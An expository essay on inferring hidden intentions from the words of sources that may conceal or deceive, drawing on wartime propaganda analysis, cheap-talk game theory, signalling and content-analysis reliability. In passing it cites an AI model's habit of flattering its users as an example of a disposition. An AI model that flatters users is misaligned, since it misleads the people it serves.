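# Inferring hidden states of mind from the words of a source that may conceal them

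## What it means to infer a hidden state from words

People often have to judge what someone intends, feels or knows when the only evidence is what that person says or writes. Intelligence analysts do this with the speeches of foreign governments, clinicians with what patients say, and researchers with the output of AI models. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so the judgement is always an inference, and it becomes harder when the speaker has a reason to mislead.

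Wartime radio monitoring is a clear case. Early in the Second World War, the American official Breckinridge Long feared that embassy closings would cut off diplomatic reporting, and looked to foreign radio to fill the gap. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received money for a monitoring service on 26 February 1941, according to the CIA's *FBIS Against the Axis*. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955), a RAND Corporation study, examines how the FCC's analysts tried to determine an opponent's next moves from his propaganda. One question they faced was whether Germany would mount an offensive against Russia in 1943, according to *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, the CIA's review of his later book.

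An invented example illustrates a real difficulty these analysts faced. It is April of that year. All winter, German announcers have promised that the army will advance when the snow melts, but for the past two weeks they have talked about endurance and given no dates. The leadership may have given up the offensive, or it may have decided to attack and want to surprise the enemy. Or the propaganda ministry may have a new department head with different tastes.

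### Sources, hidden states and indicators

The *source* is the person, government, company or AI model whose words the analyst reads. A *hidden state* is an intention, emotion, belief, piece of knowledge or disposition that the analyst cannot observe directly. An *indicator* is a feature of a message that the analyst takes as evidence about a hidden state. In the April example, the German government is the source, its plan (or lack of one) is the hidden state, and the missing dates are the indicator. The missing dates are evidence only if they differ from the *baseline*, the source's usual way of speaking. If the announcers had never given dates, the analyst could infer nothing from their absence in April.

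Treating a government as one source is a simplification. An announcer reads a script that a propagandist wrote, and the propagandist may know only part of what the leaders have decided. Krippendorff (1967), in *An Examination of Content Analysis*, notes that the wartime analysts had to consider both what the propagandist said and where he stood within the ruling elite.

Different hidden states leave different traces. An intention usually takes preparation, and when a plan needs many people's cooperation, the source has to prepare them too. The analyst therefore looks at what the source tells its own side to expect, at timing, and at subjects the source suddenly stops mentioning. Emotion often shows more in how a source speaks than in what it speaks about. The psychologist George Mahl, whose work Krippendorff describes, took stuttering, needless repetition and corrected sentences as signs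 of anxiety because speakers do not control them. Knowledge shows in what a source takes for granted, such as a detail that only someone who had seen a document could know. A disposition is a lasting tendency, such as a readiness to lie under pressure or an AI model's habit of flattering its users. One message reveals very little about a disposition, because a disposition concerns how the source behaves over many occasions, including some that have not yet arisen.

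Inferences about hidden states also differ in how they can be checked. Historians can compare an inferred intention with captured orders or, less safely, with later events. If leaders drop a plan in May, an analyst who inferred it correctly in April will look wrong in July. No archive records exactly how frightened a speaker was. *Validity* is the degree to which an inference matches the hidden state it is about. *Reliability* is the degree to which independent coders, the people who sort passages into categories, give the same text the same code. Reliability is much easier to measure, but it does not guarantee validity, since ten coders can all agree that a speech sounds confident when the speaker is terrified.

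### How far the source works against the analyst

A cooperative source wants the analyst to get the answer right, like a patient describing a pain to a doctor. An indifferent source is writing for other readers or for no one. A diarist, for example, doesn't try to mislead historians, but the diary may contain little that they need. A concealing source removes indicators, while a deceiving source adds false ones. The worst case is a deceiving source that knows the analyst's methods, because it can fake the indicators the analyst relies on. If German propagandists had learnt that the FCC watched for dates, they could have included or omitted dates as it suited them.

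A source can be at different points on this scale for different subjects. A patient may talk openly about their pain but conceal their drinking. A government at war would prefer to tell its enemy nothing, but it also has to address its own population, often through radio broadcasts that the enemy can also hear. Krippendorff observes that broadcasting did much to organise large-scale political action and offered useful intelligence about the internal state of a nation at war.

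How easily a source can fake an indicator depends on what connects it to the hidden state. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which an insincere source can also produce, from indices, which are hard to fake.

### False statements that are not lies

Suppose a reporter asks a minister in May whether the army will attack that summer, and the army attacks in July. The minister could have responded in several ways that would have left the reporter unaware of the coming attack.

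| Response | What the minister says | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | The minister knows of the plan and withholds it |
| Evasion | "Our soldiers are ready for anything." | The minister answers a question that the reporter did not ask |
| Misleading truth | "I have signed no order to attack." | The statement is true, and the minister intends to sign on Monday |
| Lie | "We shall stay on the defensive." | The minister believes this to be false and wants the reporter to believe it |
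| Sincere self-ignorance | "I would never send these men into another attack." | The minister means it, and gives way when the generals insist |

An analyst who checks each sentence for accuracy may catch a lie but will miss a true statement that misleads. Silence and evasion contain nothing to check, but they can still be indicators if this minister normally gives straight answers.

Establishing that a source is sincere shows what it believes, but its beliefs about itself may be wrong. The minister's statement about his own disposition is false, but even a perfect lie detector would pass it because he believes it. The same is true of a spokesman who denies a plan because nobody has told him about it. Krippendorff mentions that a patient's denial of a symptom may alert a sharp observer to that very symptom, whether or not the patient is aware of it.

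### Representational and instrumental reading

Take one sentence from the imagined April broadcasts: "The summer will bring hard fighting, and the nation must be patient."

In a *representational reading*, the analyst takes the words as a direct expression of what the source thinks or feels. On this reading, the leaders expect a hard summer with slow progress, so the analyst judges an offensive less likely. In an *instrumental reading*, the analyst takes the words as a means to affect an audience, and infers the hidden state from the choice of means. The government may want its public to be patient now because it has decided to attack, doubts that the attack will succeed quickly, and wants to keep hopes low. On this reading, the same sentence is evidence that an offensive is coming.

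The wartime analysts relied on the instrumental reading. George describes them as trying to infer Nazi propaganda strategy and the policy calculations behind it. In Krippendorff's account, the analyst goes from the wording to the strategy it serves, and then to the leaders' intentions and expectations. Each step needs assumptions about what the government wants from its public and how it tries to get it. The method is weakest here, because a clever analyst can think of a purpose for almost any sentence, and one who already suspects an offensive will tend to think of purposes that fit.

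The representational reading fails when it is too risky for the source to speak plainly. Krippendorff gives the example of someone who lives under Stalinist rule and opposes it. Such a person would be foolish to use the word "dictatorship" freely in public, and would more likely argue about working conditions and living standards. Anyone who counted the person's words would conclude that they cared about economics.

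Not every word is calculated, though. In a diagnostic interview, Krippendorff writes, a patient may simultaneously convey the subject itself, a present feeling, what the clinician ought to think, and something the patient would rather not reveal. Some of these remarks serve a purpose and others slip out. Reading the ones that slip out as instrumental gives, in his view, entirely inadequate interpretations. The analyst therefore has to judge how much control the source had over each indicator, since a source has more control over a scripted broadcast than over a stammer.

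### From describing texts to inferring what lies behind them

*Content analysis*, the systematic study of messages by sorting their parts into categories, began as a way of describing texts. Krippendorff divides its history up to 1967 into five phases. In the first, journalists studied newspapers. An 1893 study showed that religion, science and literature had lost ground to gossip, sports and scandal in leading New York papers. In the 1930s social scientists brought in concepts such as attitude and stereotype, and extended the work to radio and film. During the Second World War, American policy makers wanted to know what Germany would do and cared little whether its broadcasts were biased, so analysts began to reason from texts to the conditions that had produced them. In the fourth phase psychologists, historians and literary scholars took up the method, and in the fifth, which had barely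 begun when Krippendorff wrote, researchers turned to computers.

The standard definition of content analysis was narrower than the wartime practice. The first general textbook, published by the communication researcher Bernard Berelson in 1952, defined it as a technique for the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Manifest content is, roughly, what readers would agree is there. Franzosi's *Content Analysis* shows that the founders of the method deliberately excluded latent meaning. They worried about agreement between coders, and the political scientist Harold Lasswell objected that coding a latent meaning already involved interpretation.

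Krippendorff argued that analysts give up too much if they admit only the meanings on which readers agree. They can then find only the most obvious meanings, and a source with something to hide will keep it out of those. He illustrated this with an episode from eighteenth-century Sweden. The state clergy suspected that a popular collection of 90 hymns, the *Songs of Zion*, was spreading the doctrine of a dissenting sect, the Moravian Brethren. Significant symbols appeared in these hymns about as often as in the official hymnal, which seemed to clear the songs. But the sect's opponents in Germany had described how it gave new meanings to familiar words. A clergyman named Kumblaeus then examined the key symbols in their contexts and found that the two books used them differently.

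Other researchers made inference part of the definition of content analysis. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood described it as a procedure for making inferences about sources and receivers from the messages they exchange. By 1980 Krippendorff had defined it, in a textbook that Franzosi quotes, as a technique for making "replicable and valid inferences from data to their context".

The turn to forecasting had critics. *Analyzing Russian Propaganda*, an article on the sociologist Siegfried Kracauer's qualitative method, describes a tendency to treat messages as a code that, once translated, would reveal their composers' hidden intentions, and traces doubts about this approach back to the 1940s. The criticism has force because a code has a key that gives each symbol one meaning, and no such key exists for intentions. An analyst can hope, at most, for an indicator that appears more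 often when the hidden state is present than when it is absent.

### How far an indicator should move a judgement

Krippendorff asks his readers to imagine that "freedom" is the most frequent political symbol in one country and "dictatorship" in another. The people of the first country may be freer, or they may talk about freedom because they lack it. One can't tell which from the count without knowing how common such talk is among both free and unfree people.

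The *likelihood ratio* puts this comparison into a number. It is the probability of the indicator if the hidden state is present, divided by its probability if the state is absent. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form. Write H for the hidden state and E for the indicator:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

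The left side is the odds on the hidden state after the analyst has seen the indicator. The right side is the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose announcers stop giving dates in 60% of cases where a government has a plan to attack, and in 20% of cases where it has none. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. An analyst who starts with a 10% probability of a plan has odds of 1 to 9. When the announcers stop giving dates, the analyst multiplies these odds by 3 to get 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

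Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such situations, 10 involve a plan, and the dates disappear in 6 of them. The dates also disappear in 18 of the 90 situations without a plan, so 6 of the 24 disappearances, or a quarter, involve a plan. An attack is still unlikely even though the indicator accompanies most plans, because situations without a plan are much more common. If the dates stay in, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, and the probability of a plan falls from 10% to about 5%.

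The percentages are harder to get right than the arithmetic. Nobody in 1943 had a hundred comparable springs to count, so an analyst would have had to estimate both figures from the source's past conduct, assuming its habits had not changed. A source working against the analyst can change those habits, and an analyst who doesn't notice will keep multiplying the odds by 3. If the source conceals its plans by holding the announcers to their usual wording, the 60% falls towards 20%, the ratio approaches 1, and the indicator becomes worthless. If it omits the dates as a bluff when it has no plan, the 20% rises, and once it passes 60%, missing dates are evidence against an attack.

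## When an interested source's words can carry information

A government bluffs only if it expects to gain from it. The leaders in the April example might drop the dates as a trick or keep them to hide a real plan, depending on which belief in a listener would benefit them. So before estimating how often an indicator accompanies a plan, an analyst needs some idea of what the source wants its listener to do.

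Two extreme cases are easy to analyze. If the source and the listener want the same outcome in every situation, the source can tell the truth. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) gives the example of a bomb disposal squad. At the other extreme, the German government in April wants its enemy to expect no offensive, whether or not one is coming. It would send the same message either way, so the likelihood ratio of that message is 1. The economist Thomas Schelling noted this contrast in 1960, according to *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024). Most sources fall between these extremes, and the standard model of communication was developed from those intermediate cases.

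### The cheap-talk model

*Cheap talk* is communication that is free to send, not binding and impossible to verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much of it a sensible listener can believe. In their model, a sender knows something a receiver does not, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects both.

Imagine a field commander who tells headquarters how badly he needs reinforcements. His need, θ, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Headquarters sends an amount a, and wants it to match the need exactly. The commander wants b more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the error:

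Headquarters' loss = (a − θ)²

Commander's loss = (a − θ − b)²

Both sides know b. Only the commander knows θ.

If a commander wants even slightly more than he needs, headquarters can't work out his exact need from the number he reports. Suppose he wants 0.05 more (b = 0.05) and headquarters believes whatever number it hears. If he needs 0.50, he will report 0.55. If headquarters starts to subtract 0.05, he will add more.

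Vague reports can still carry information because they make small exaggerations impossible. If the two sides use only the words "little", "some" and "a lot", the commander can no longer add 0.05 to his report. To exaggerate at all, he must use the next word up, which may bring him far more than he wants.

The boundaries between the words follow from one condition. Call three neighbouring boundaries t₀, t₁ and t₂. When headquarters hears a word, it knows only which interval the need lies in, so its best choice is the midpoint. A commander whose need is exactly t₁ must be indifferent between the word below and the word above. If he preferred the higher word, commanders with slightly smaller needs would prefer it too, and the boundary would be in the wrong place. His ideal amount, t₁ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

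(t₁ + b) − (t₀ + t₁)/2 = (t₁ + t₂)/2 − (t₁ + b)

This rearranges to

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it.

If b = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 wider than the last. Three intervals then have widths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so x is about 0.133 and the boundaries are near 0.133 and 0.467. Headquarters responds to the three words with about 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. At the lower boundary the commander needs 0.133 and would like 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300. Four intervals would require 4x + 1.2 = 1, which makes x negative, so headquarters can tell at most three messages apart at this gap.

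With only two words, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2b, which falls to zero when b reaches 1/4. At that gap or any larger one, the commander's words convey no information. In general, N words require 2bN(N − 1) to be less than 1.

| Gap b | Most messages headquarters can tell apart | Boundaries | Headquarters' average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
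| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The words differ in how much they reveal. At b = 1/20, "little" narrows the need to a range of 0.13, while "a lot" covers more than half of the scale. The commander has no motive to understate his need, so headquarters can take him fairly literally when he says he needs little.

The commander's temptation to exaggerate also hurts him. Wolitzky's slides show that his average loss equals headquarters' loss plus b², a total of about 0.018 when b = 1/20. If he could bind himself to report the exact truth, he would lose only 0.0025. Headquarters already allows for the exaggeration, so he gains nothing from it on average.

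These figures are upper limits. If headquarters ignores every message, the commander has no reason to choose his words with care, and headquarters is then right to ignore them. This is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Game theorists call it a *babbling equilibrium*, and every cheap-talk game has one. Sobel and Crawford argued informally that people will settle on the most informative equilibrium instead, and later work gives that some formal support. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof of Sobel and Crawford's existence theorem and supplied a correct proof.

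A source that always argues for the same thing may still be informative about something else. Wolitzky's slides describe a seller who has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either one. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for one good on its own, since the seller would praise anything. But the seller can credibly say which good is better, because it earns the same from either sale. In the slides' example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both parties better off. If the seller earned even slightly more on one good, though, it would have a reason to recommend that one every time.

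### How people behave in the laboratory

This theory can rarely be tested in real conversations, because nobody can measure the gap between two people's wishes, but an experimenter can set that gap. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, set it in a game played by students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then picked an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number. The sender earned most when the action exceeded the number by a gap d, which both players knew. No two students played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

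The table compares the correlations that the most informative equilibrium predicts with those in the data. The first pair of columns shows how much the messages revealed, and the second pair shows how closely receivers followed them.

| Gap d | Number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
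| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The results matched the main prediction that senders would reveal less, and receivers would trust them less, as the gap grew. But except at the smallest gap, senders were more honest than the theory allows. Even at a gap of 4, where the theory predicts that messages carry no information, they carried some.

The messages were not literally true either. When a sender at the largest gap reported a 5, 44% of the time the secret number was 1, and only 5% of the time it was 9. Because all five numbers came up about equally often, a sender who had seen a 1 was roughly nine times as likely to report a 5 as one who had seen a 9. A receiver who took the 5 at face value would have aimed too high, since the average number behind it was 3.25, but the message was still good evidence about the secret number.

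The receivers made poor use of this information. At the largest gap they earned an average of 65.8 points a round, when they could have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The senders earned 36.9 points, more than the 29.5 the theory predicted. Some receivers evidently trusted the messages too much, and their losses roughly matched the senders' gains.

Senders may be so honest because some people dislike lying, or because people reason only a few steps ahead. In the second explanation, which Cai and Wang explore, some senders tell the truth and some receivers believe them. Slightly more sophisticated senders expect to be believed, so they exaggerate by the full gap, and slightly more sophisticated receivers subtract it. About three quarters of the students fitted one of these types. A different model, in which players understand each other correctly but make random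 mistakes, also fitted the data pretty well, so the experiment does not establish the cause. In a session of 31 rounds, the students showed no clear movement towards the equilibrium as they gained practice.

Later experiments have found the same pattern. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* reports that senders still exaggerate and still reveal excess information when they write free text, which addresses the worry that choosing from a menu of numbers causes artificial exaggeration. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, also reports that senders revealed more than the equilibrium predicts. When the experimenters cut the game from five states to three, however, play moved closer to the equilibrium. This suggests that part of the excess honesty comes from the difficulty of working out the best lie. A propaganda ministry has the staff and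 time to work it out, and far more at stake than a student in a laboratory, so an analyst would be unwise to count on the same honesty from it.

### Costs, signals and indices

An insincere source can copy any words that it loses nothing by saying, but it will not copy an act if it would lose more by doing so than it would gain from the deception. The economist Michael Spence made this argument in 1973 about education and jobs.

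Suppose an employer pays 100 to workers it thinks able and 60 to the rest, but cannot see ability directly. A degree costs an able student 25 in money and effort, and a less able student 50. If the employer takes a degree as a sign of ability, having one raises pay by 40, so only the able student gains by getting one. The employer can then rely on the degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. Saying "I am very able" would not work, because both students could say it equally easily.

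The size of the cost matters less than the difference between the two costs. If the degree cost everyone 25, everyone would take it and the employer would learn nothing. Analysts can easily miss this when they infer that an act is sincere because it is costly. Moving ten divisions to a border is expensive, but it reveals an intention to attack only if a bluffing government would not have thought the bluff worth the expense.

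A source's words can also carry information when they only risk harming the source later. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a diplomatic threat can inform even though making it does no immediate harm to the state that makes it, because a threat over an important security matter may cause a breach in relations that extends well beyond the dispute. A state that cares little about the issue has reason not to run that risk, so the listener can infer something about how much a state cares from whether it makes a threat.

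Checking also changes the source's incentives. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify what it hears. In those models, even silence can reveal what a source knows. If all suppliers hold certified test scores, those with the best scores publish them, so buyers assume that a silent supplier has a lower score. The next-best suppliers then have a reason to publish too, and so on down to the worst. This reasoning fails if some suppliers never took the test, just as a spokesman's silence means little if nobody has briefed him.

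Jervis brought these questions into the study of foreign policy with *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which combined Schelling's work on bargaining with the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people manage the impressions they make. For Jervis, a *signal*, such as an ambassador's protest or a promise in a speech, gets its meaning from convention, so an insincere source can send one too. An *index* is a statement or act that the observer believes is tied to the hidden state. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of him, contrasts signals "on the cheap" with indices that are too costly or too integral to the actor to fake.

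Jervis's category is therefore wider than Spence's. A stammer or a detail from a secret document may be an index even though it takes the speaker no money or effort to produce. Economists call the academic degree in Spence's example a "signal", but Jervis would consider it closer to an index.

An index depends on the observer's belief that it is tied to the source's state of mind, and that belief can be wrong. An analyst who relies on an index should be able to explain what produces the tie and why the source would find it hard to break.

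### Speaking to two audiences

A second listener who wants something different can also keep a source honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analysed the simplest case, in which a sender knows which of two states is true and talks to two audiences, each of which acts on what it believes.

Suppose a firm knows whether its prospects are good or poor and speaks to two audiences. Let v be what the firm gains when the first audience believes the truth rather than the opposite, and let w be what it gains when the second audience does. Both gains can depend on whether prospects are good or poor, and either can be negative. In private, the firm can speak credibly to the first audience only if v is at least zero in both states, and to the second only if w is. In public, it has to tell both audiences the same thing, so only the sum v + w has to be at least zero in both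 states.

The cases in the table follow examples that Farrell and Gibbons discuss, but the numbers are invented. The first figure in each pair applies when prospects are good, and the second when they are poor.

| Audiences | v | w | v + w | What the firm can credibly say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders, and a rival that matters little | +4, +4 | −2, +2 | +2, +6 | The truth to lenders in private, and to both in public |
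| Lenders, and a rival that matters a lot | +4, +4 | −6, +6 | −2, +10 | The truth to lenders in private, nothing in public |
| Bond raters and a union | +5, −3 | −3, +5 | +2, +2 | Nothing to either in private, the truth to both in public |

The firm always wants its rival to think the market is poor and stay out. In the first row, it cares more about its lenders, so their presence keeps its statements truthful and the rival learns something true. In the second row, the rival's possible entry matters so much that a firm with good prospects would play them down. Lenders know this, so they don't believe public statements that they would have trusted in private.

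In the third row, neither audience could trust the firm if it spoke to them privately. The firm always wants a high bond rating, which tempts it to sound profitable, and it always wants modest wage demands, which tempts it to sound poor. In public these temptations conflict because both audiences hear the same claim. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that a politician who addresses liberal and conservative voters together may be in the same position, because a claim that wins over one group loses the other.

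Public speech can be less believable than private speech. If heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, they might play to the crowd and say nothing of substance. The writer of a reference may likewise be less honest when its subject will read it. In the two-state model, a sender who would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together. This can fail when there are three types of sender. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) found cases in which a sender can convey information in private but cannot make any credible public statement.

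Sometimes the source would rather not be credible. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. An employee who learns she has lost will leave. If each would stay for an even chance at the post, the boss keeps both by saying nothing, and he may avoid any meeting where he could answer honestly. His silence gives no hint of who has won, because he prefers silence either way.

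Some laboratory evidence indicates that speakers respond to who else is listening. In an experiment with one sender and several receivers, Battaglini and Makarov (*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*) found clear evidence that adding an audience changed the sender's communication with the original receiver. As in games with a single receiver, more information was conveyed where the theory allows full honesty than where it allows only babbling, meaning messages that carry no information.

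The first two rows of the table are hard for an analyst to tell apart in practice, because they have the same audiences and differ only in how much the rival matters to the firm. When a wartime government addresses its own public over stations the enemy can hear, its need to prepare the public may keep it partly honest, or its fear of the enemy may lead it to broadcast nothing informative. Knowing that there are two audiences isn't enough to determine which has happened. The analyst also needs to estimate what the government would lose with each audience.

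### Why behaviour alone does not fix what a source wants

All these models assume that the listener knows what the source wants. Headquarters knows the gap b exactly, and the lenders know how much the firm fears its rival. Outside a model, the analyst has to infer what the source wants from the same words and acts that those wants are supposed to explain.

Suppose headquarters does not know b, and a commander whose honesty is unknown reports a need of 0.6. He may need 0.6 and be telling the truth, need 0.4 and be adding 0.2, or need 0.8 and be understating it because he is proud and hates to ask for help. Each explanation combines an aim with a way of pursuing it, and all three would lead to the same report.

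Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone, even more of it, is not enough. They considered an AI system that tries to learn what people want by watching what they do. They describe a person by two hidden parts. A *reward function*, R, gives how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, p, turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π, where p(R) = π.

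Unlike any real analyst, the observer in this setting knows the person's whole policy, π, and can predict everything the person will do. It still cannot recover the person's reward function, R, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. For example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π would behave the same way whatever the person valued.

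That planner is absurd, but preferring simpler explanations would not rule out every absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, several absurd explanations are among the simplest available. In one, the person has no preferences and acts as he does regardless. In another, he values each action only because he takes it.

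A third, more disturbing kind of rival reverses both p and R in the correct explanation. The person it describes wants the opposite of what the real one wants but always does the worst thing for his own aims, so he behaves identically. Describing him takes hardly any more code, since the program only has to flip two signs. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell a person who wants peace and works for it from one who wants war and always acts against that aim.

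Parts of the argument are less firm than the theorem. What counts as simple depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that flipping a sign is easy in any reasonable language. They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, partly because real human biases are full of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

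Armstrong and Mindermann accept the objection that people routinely infer each other's wishes and often agree about them. They conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation or a preference for simplicity. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which aims are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. For example, someone who sees a man run for a bus and miss it assumes that he wanted to catch it. But the man's movements would also fit a wish to miss the bus, if he chose his speed to make sure he did.

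Such assumptions rule out many explanations, such as that a government wants to lose its wars and wins them by mistake. The theorem matters more when several reasonable explanations remain. A minister who denies a plan and then carries it out may have lied, changed his mind, or given way to his generals, and ordinary beliefs about ministers allow all three. To choose among them, an intelligence analyst needs another kind of evidence, such as a record of when the orders went out.

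The shared assumptions also vary between groups. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An analyst who reads a foreign government's statements has assumptions about what a sensible government would want, and that government's officials may not share them.

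## Turning messages into reliable data

The April example depends on the observation that German announcers gave dates for an advance all winter and then stopped. An analyst who merely remembers hearing fewer dates may have listened to different programmes, or may have started paying attention only after hearing a rumour. To guard against this, content analysts decide in advance which messages to read and what to record about them. A second person then follows the same rules to check whether they get the same result.

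### Samples and units

A government at war broadcasts more than a small staff can read, so analysts usually take a sample. Samples from different periods have to be comparable. If the monitors recorded mostly news bulletins in winter and mostly farm programmes in April, mentions of dates would disappear from the data even though no announcer had changed his habits. To prevent this, analysts usually sort the broadcasts by station, programme and time of day, then draw at random from each group. Taking every seventh day would be a mistake because every day in the sample would fall on the same day of the week.

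Analysts often have to work with whatever somebody happened to keep. In their encyclopedia article *Content Analysis*, Matilda White Riley and Clarice Stoll advise researchers to reconstruct how such a collection came about. Letters may be missing from a file, and the content of a diary may depend on whether its author expected anyone else to read it. Early researchers could be careless about this. A 1935 study of how the United States moved from neutrality into the First World War used some 11,000 news items from "sample issues" of newspapers, but Franzosi notes that its author did not specify the sample any further.

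The *recording unit* is the piece of text that receives one code, and the *context unit* is the larger passage that a coder may read to choose that code. For example, "It will not be long now" is a promise of an attack only if the sentence before it was about the army. The choice of unit also changes the numbers. If one sentence in a forty-sentence broadcast names a date, dates appear in 2.5% of its sentences but in 100% of the broadcasts. Small units make coding decisions easier. Riley and Stoll describe a study in which each paragraph of 46 American inspirational books was coded for themes such as "religion brings physical health". But they also warn that small units can take a message out of context.

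### The codebook and its coders

A *codebook* is the set of written rules that defines each category. For the April broadcasts, one rule might read, "Code yes if the broadcast names a day, month or season in which German troops will advance." This rule leaves unclear whether to count "when the snow melts", or a date that an announcer quotes from a British newspaper to mock it. The analyst has to settle such cases in the codebook, preferably before anyone codes the April broadcasts.

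Lasswell's wartime group built its categories from a theory of politics. According to Franzosi, coders recorded whether a statement treated a political symbol favourably, unfavourably or neutrally, and by what standard, most often strength or morality. "Britain is weak" and "Britain is wicked" would both count as unfavourable, but under different standards. An analyst who recorded only how favourable the statements were would miss a shift from contempt to moral outrage.

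"Content analysis stands or falls by its categories", Berelson wrote, and Krippendorff showed how much freedom analysts have in choosing them. There are nᵐ ways to sort m different items into n categories, so twenty words and two categories allow about a million schemes. An analyst who picks the scheme to suit a hypothesis can make almost any text support it. Analysts can reduce this risk by developing the codebook on one set of texts and testing the hypothesis on another, with coders who don't know which period each text comes from.

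Coders need training, sometimes a lot. Krippendorff mentions a study of writings on international relations whose coders attended a semester-long seminar. In another study, on the values of Soviet and American elites, agreement between coders was discouraging for a long time, but improved after the researchers added a rule and the coders discussed their differences. He was uneasy about this process. Coders bring their own habits of reading, which interact with the written rules in ways that nobody records. When agreement is high enough, the analyst knows that the coders are following some rule consistently, but not necessarily which one. One way to find out is to give the codebook to coders who took no part in the discussions.

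### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders each answer yes or no to the question about dates for ten broadcasts. Both answer yes for three and no for five, and they disagree about the other two. They agree 80% of the time, but they would sometimes have agreed even if they had answered at random. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) begins with this simplest case, two coders and two possible answers. The observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.20. To find the expected disagreement, put all 20 answers into one pool. It contains 8 yeses (two for each of the three joint yeses, and one for each disagreement) and 12 noes. The chance that two answers drawn from this pool will differ is

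(2 × 8 × 12) / (20 × 19) = 192/380 ≈ 0.505

so

α = 1 − 0.20/0.505 ≈ 0.60

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers customarily want at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. These coders fall short of both thresholds. But ten broadcasts are too few to settle the matter, since alpha would have been 0.81 if the coders had agreed on a yes for one of the two disputed broadcasts.

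Percent agreement is most misleading when a category is rare. If one coder finds a date in 5 of 100 broadcasts and the other, who has stopped paying attention, answers no every time, they agree on 95% of the broadcasts, but alpha is about −0.02, close to the 0 expected by chance.

Published research shows the same effect. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. These are four of their results:

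| What the coders looked for | Average agreement between two coders | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 99% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88% | 0.73 |
| Commercial issues | 90% | 0.37 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53% | −0.02 |

The coders agreed slightly more often about commercial issues than about fiscal policy, but few texts concerned commercial issues, so most of that agreement was on texts where the topic was obviously absent. They agreed about emotive rhetoric no more often than chance would predict. They had deliberately skipped training and discussion and had reconstructed the codebooks from published articles, so a trained team would probably have agreed more often.

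### Frequency, presence and co-occurrence

Early content analysts mostly counted how often a word or theme occurred. One announcer's slip of the tongue barely changes the total, and counting can pick up a general mood. In a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that Krippendorff describes, researchers used a computer to score the emotional intensity of the words in documents from the main decision makers. The daily scores correlated with the Dow Jones average, which suggests that they reflected international tension, although nobody knows exactly what moves share prices.

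A high count is often ambiguous. Riley and Stoll point out that it might reflect how strongly one person holds an attitude, how many people share it, or how much effect the source expects from repetition. Krippendorff adds that a frequently repeated word can lose its meaning and become a habit.

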